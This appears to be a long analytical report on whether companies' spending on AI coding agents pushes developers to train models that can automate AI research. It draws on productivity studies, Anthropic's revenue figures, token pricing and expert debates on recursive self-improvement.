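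High scores on such tests may not mean much for the pace of AI research. In a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and people with strong forecasting records agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks. Many already expected models to max out the benchmark by 2027. They would learn more from AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. If that happened, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration would be 20.5%, and the forecasters' would be 18%. Such projects take much longer to run and score, which is one reason AI research ability has become harder to measure as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues named this problem in the title of their November update.

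Anthropic has published one experiment that comes closer to an open-ended project. It gave a group of Claude agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model well when the only supervisor is a weaker model. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by how much they closed the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 60 with weak supervision and 80 with correct answers, closing 23% of the gap would bring it to 64.6, and closing 97% to 79.4.

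Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Whether models are learning research judgement

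Anthropic considers research judgement the main remaining advantage of its human staff. To test its models' judgement, the company found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

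Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its staff. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly half the time, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be better about 42% of the time overall. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, though the judge was also a Claude model and may be biased towards Claude's suggestions.

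#### The case that AI research will follow mathematics

In November 2026, the technology podcaster Patel wrote that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. Patel had previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI is automating proofs but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without that ability.

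According to Patel, this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so proving conjectures is only part of their goal. An AI developer mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, even if nobody understands why. Agents that try thousands of combinations of existing ideas could therefore be very valuable.

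Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers already saw its central mechanism, attention, as a promising way to process long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by putting the available pieces together. If even a major breakthrough was mostly a combination of known ideas, agents may need less originality than people assume.

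Anthropic makes a related argument that major new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That work is much more like debugging than inventing a new field. If Anthropic is right, coding skill carries over to a large part of what researchers do, even if models never learn to choose important questions.

#### The case that open-ended research is different

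In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They think most tests of progress toward self-improving AI use verifiable tasks. In their CRUX project, they instead had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

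The rejected papers are evidence against the claim that agents can already do a researcher's whole job. They are weaker evidence against Patel's argument, because reviewers look for originality and clear explanation. A developer could profit from an unoriginal change that made training 5% cheaper, even if no conference would accept a paper about it.

Patel's comparison with mathematics has a weakness too, because checking an AI research result is often slow and expensive. A computer can verify a formal proof, and the proof stays correct, but a training method may work well on a small model and fail on a large one, as happened with the method Claude's agents found for weak supervision. To check a method properly, a developer may need weeks and thousands of chips, so agents can't try everything, and research depends more on choosing well which ideas to test.

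People who have considered this evidence still disagree about what it implies. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that yields AI better than any human expert, at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel doesn't think current models can automate all office work, and grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that their weak ability to learn on the job limits how useful they are.

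#### What coding practice might teach

Some kinds of judgement may be closer to coding than others. A programmer looking for a bug has to decide what to check next, and a wrong choice can waste hours. Several sessions in Anthropic's test were similar investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Debugging for customers could plausibly make an agent better at choosing what to check, because it soon learns whether its guess was right.

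A research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and agents don't practice choosing one when they fix bugs that customers report. Coding practice is therefore more likely to help agents choose the next step in an investigation than decide which one to start.

The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview could have come from coding practice, from training on research tasks or from a general rise in ability. Separating these causes would take the same kind of controlled training comparison as for mathematics. Without one, the main reason to expect coding skill to transfer is that debugging resembles day-to-day research. Coding skill can help AI research directly even if it doesn't transfer, since Anthropic's researchers already use the coding agent that the company sells.

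## What could weaken the demand or turn it elsewhere

Programmers' spending can influence training only while it lasts, and it helps AI research only if customers want skills that researchers also need. In 2026, companies began complaining about their AI bills, Anthropic's growth slowed, and AI developers put more effort into selling agents for office work.

### What companies pay per programmer

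*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company that let its developers use as many tokens as they liked. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Developers were opening about 1.7 times as many pull requests by then, so the cost per pull request rose about twelvefold, from roughly $1.60 to $19.

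That is still cheap compared with a programmer's pay. If a programmer costs the company $15,000 a month, an $856 tool pays for itself if it makes the programmer 6% more productive. But another twentyfold increase would bring the bill to about $17,000, more than the programmer costs.

Usage charges also make bills hard to predict, because the charges depend on how many tokens the agents need. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes the complaints about AI spending in mid-2026, which OpenAI's Sam Altman called "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey covered all uses of AI, however, and a company that builds more software with the same staff may not save any money.

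Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years, but in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in signed business still to deliver, less than it earned in the following quarter. Some organisations have already pulled back, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

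### Selling a coding assistant with someone else's model

Cursor was a private company until SpaceX bought it, so it did not have to publish its profit margins. But Anthropic's accounts show how much a seller gains by owning the model. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers' tokens in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue.

Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a subscription and uses Claude. The table compares what Cursor would have left if it pays Anthropic's normal token prices with what Anthropic would have left if it sells the same subscription itself.

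| Tokens used, at Anthropic's prices | Left for Cursor | Left for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $5 | $17.75 |
| $30 | a loss of $10 | $15.50 |

The real gap may be smaller, because a large buyer can negotiate discounts and the 15 cents is an average across all of Anthropic's products. The 15 cents also excludes the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on computing to develop its models. Still, such a gap helps explain why Cursor trained its own model.

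### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to the CNBC figures that Tsai quotes. Growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from preliminary figures that revenue barely grew between July and September. 华尔街见闻 relays an estimate of monthly growth of 3.4% to 6.6%, down from about 33% earlier in the year.

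Anthropic only partly explained the 97-point fall in its revenue growth rate. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%, so they account for only about five points of the fall.

Anthropic gave two other causes for its operating loss of $567 million: $5 billion of computing power rented on short contracts and $2 billion in charges for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Both raised costs without reducing sales, so they don't explain the slowdown. If anything, the expensive rentals suggest that Anthropic was short of chips, though it may have wanted some of them for research.

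Mowshowitz offers other reasons for the slowdown. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and the way Anthropic retained data for its Fable model put some customers off. People may also use less AI in the summer. If customers left for a better model, Anthropic has more reason to improve its own, so slower growth could strengthen market pull.

OpenAI also disappointed investors. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支*, a report for a Chinese business news site, puts its revenue run-rate at about $50 billion at the end of September, when the market had expected nearly $70 billion. Cheaper models may have slowed revenue growth at both companies. 华尔街见闻 cites Ramp data showing that companies' token use kept growing quickly while their spending stayed flat or fell, and attributes the difference to open models. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*,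 argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market. A customer who could switch to one can demand a discount from Anthropic without leaving.

Lower prices can also attract more use. 中财网's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, describes September price cuts of 20% on ordinary tokens and 60% on repeated input. It claims October token use was at least 1.5 times the third-quarter average. At that level, revenue from ordinary tokens would rise 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), while revenue from repeated input would fall 40% (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). Coding agents resend a lot of input, so customers could use them much more without paying more.

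The article also claims that the cuts cost Anthropic nearly $40 billion in yearly revenue. That would be $3.3 billion in September alone, more than five times the reduction Anthropic reported for the whole quarter, so the article's figures need caution. But growth seems to have picked up, since Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run-rate at the end of October is about 18% above the third-quarter average.

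A real fall in revenue would put Anthropic's research at risk, because the company spends four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers. The effect might take time to appear, because Anthropic has about $895 billion in spending commitments and owes much of that money regardless of customer demand. If demand fell suddenly, the company could at first have more chips available for research.

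### What customers get for the money

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each merged per month within a year. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusting for the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises from 20 pull requests to 32 while the coworkers' output rises from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 32/22, or about 1.45. The main estimate was 1.46. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at about the same time, so it could have come from AI or from other changes at the company.

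If pull requests are a fair measure of value, the tool was a bargain at that rate. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The typical change also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study cannot show how much the extra code was worth to the company.

Output roughly tripled among the heaviest quarter of AI users and did not rise among light users, though this may be because productive developers use AI more. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was about 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies may therefore keep spending heavily on AI for some developers and new projects while limiting its use elsewhere.

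Another result raises doubts about whether customers will pay for more capable models. AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three Claude releases, including Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The evidence is weak because only 36 developers worked without AI after the last release, and the method misses any improvement that reached everyone at once.

Code review became harder to keep up with because the company's pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI developers can sell automated review as another product, but customers then pay for agents to check the work of other agents.

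*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work further, from writing code to releasing software. It combines the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, and matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

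| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for human work. A simplified version of their model has only one stage and gives the two inputs equal weight:

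Output = [0.5 × (AI output)^(−3) + 0.5 × (human work)^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, total output is also 1. Raising AI output to 2.8 with human work unchanged raises total output to 1.24. Even unlimited AI output would raise it only to 1.26.

If this is right, customers who already have good coding agents gain little by paying for more code, and would gain more from agents that can review, test and release it. Spending could level off if agents remain poor at those jobs, or keep growing if they improve. Reviewing and testing other people's work is also closer to what AI researchers do than writing more code is, so this shift could make commercial training more useful for research.

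New software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. That is a bad sign for independent developers who hope to pay their AI bills from sales. It is less relevant to banks or manufacturers, which write much of their software for their own staff. The study leaves out most internal and business software, so it may miss the benefits to the customers who pay the most for coding assistants.

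### From coding agents to office agents

AI developers are also selling agents to people who do not program. Rijo quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Cowork, which reads files, moves between applications and completes office tasks while "the underlying code is abstracted away". In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat product, so a user can go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. According to Patience, Google has launched a single Gemini agent for work.

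Companies spend much less on AI per office worker than per programmer, but there are more office workers. Suppose a company has 100 programmers who each use $856 of AI a month, as in He and colleagues' study, and 900 office workers who each use $75. The $75 is about the highest average that Anthropic's figures allow for business users without Claude Code. The programmers' AI use would cost $85,600 a month and the office workers' $67,500. If each office worker's use doubled, office workers would become the larger market.

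In the training-budget model, such a change could take effort away from coding. With b at 0.5, coding's share of the budget would fall from 80% to 50% if office work went from being worth half as much as coding to being worth the same. The budget would then have to grow by 60% for coding to get as much effort as before.

#### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI developers should expect to earn more from ordinary work than from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American workers' productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from better equipment and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

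Another reason for companies to prefer ordinary work is that much of the benefit of an invention goes to competitors and customers. An AI system that processes insurance claims saves money for the insurer that buys it, while one that discovers a new scientific principle may help everyone, including companies that paid nothing.

Erdil and Barnett also expect research to be hard to automate fully. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six rely purely on abstract reasoning. The others require abilities such as handling samples, using equipment or directing a study. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They conclude that AI developers will profit more from agents that can browse the web and operate office software than from models built to assist scientists.

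The argument explains well where most customers' money is. Coding revenue fits it, since most programmers who use coding assistants do ordinary work for businesses. The argument is less useful for predicting what AI developers will do, because a developer can immediately use a better way to train language models in everything it sells, while a bank would gain little from one. AI research also takes place almost entirely on computers, so the example of medical scientists overstates how hard AI research is to automate.

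Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that AI might speed up its own development, but thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably limit the effect. They also noted that better programming tools had not yet dramatically accelerated research. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which weakens that evidence but does not show how long the acceleration can last.

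#### How much office agents depend on code

One reply to Erdil and Barnett is that demand for office agents is also demand for coding skill. If someone asks an agent to compare 300 invoices with a list of payments, the agent can write a short program that matches the amounts and flags the differences, so the task depends on code the user may never see. Anthropic developed Cowork after people had begun using Claude Code for data analysis and documents. Office and coding agents also both need to plan, use tools and recover from errors over many steps.

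But office work requires only some of the abilities that programmers need from an agent. The invoice program might be 50 lines long, and the harder problem may be finding out why the company accepts late payments from one customer. Office agents also need to read screens and click accurately, which matters much less for work in a terminal. Few accountants need an agent that can find a fault in software running on thousands of chips. A shift toward office work would probably maintain the pressure to train agents on long tasks but reduce the reward for the advanced engineering that AI research uses.

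### Cheap, predictable tools and uncertain research

Even programmers may want something different from what researchers need. A company fixing routine bugs wants a quick, correct answer at a known price, while research can justify a long attempt that will probably fail. Suppose an agent needs $50,000 of tokens to test an idea with a 10% chance of making a $100 million training run 5% cheaper. Success would save $5 million, so the attempt is worth $500,000 on average, ten times its cost. A company would not spend $50,000 on a bug worth $500 to fix, even if success were certain.

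Actual spending differs just as sharply. The heaviest agent users among OpenAI's researchers each spend over $7,000 a day. Over 20 working days, that is more than 160 times what the company in He and colleagues' study spent per developer in April.

Pressure to reduce costs already shows in Anthropic's products. The company says in its stock-market filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Forrester expects cost to guide Anthropic's development of Claude Code more than new features do. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, sees a risk that AI will become a commodity that customers choose mostly by price. Developers would then have less commercial reason to train models for difficult work that only a few customers need.

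Making coding tasks cheaper to run can also help research. If a developer halves the tokens an agent needs to run an experiment, its researchers can run twice as many for the same money. Price pressure weakens the link between coding revenue and research only when developers save money by accepting worse performance on difficult tasks, for example by training a small model that fixes common bugs but struggles with unusual ones.

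AI developers can also avoid choosing between the two by selling several models. Sacra describes Fable as Anthropic's model for long-running projects, and it costs more than twice as much per token as Opus. A customer can send routine work to a cheaper model and save Fable for hard problems. If enough customers do this, even those with mostly simple tasks help pay for skills that researchers need.

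Anthropic's own staff use the same family of models as its customers. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Training separate models for customers and researchers would be costly, since both need agents that can read code, run commands and correct mistakes. With a shared model, customers' payments support research even if no researcher asks for a commercial feature, but researchers have to work with whatever compromises the developer makes for the market.

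#### Stronger models that customers cannot buy

AI developers do not always give customers their best model. Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, while most customers had to wait until June for Fable 5. The current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Sacra, but Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. For most coding work, that restriction is therefore weak evidence that customers can buy only a less capable model. A model that only staff can use, however, can speed up research before it earns any revenue.

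A developer that uses a model internally before releasing it may still plan to sell it after testing its safety, reducing its running costs or finding enough chips to serve it. The delay therefore does not prove that the developer built the model for its own research.

Internal models weaken the link between what customers buy today and what researchers can do. Anthropic's November statement about accelerated progress was based partly on models still to come, and current sales cannot show how much customers would pay for models they have not tried.

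If developers sell each model within a few months of developing it, customers and researchers have a similar influence on what the model learns. But a developer that kept its best models to itself for years would give up a lot of revenue, which would be strong evidence that it valued them more for its own research.
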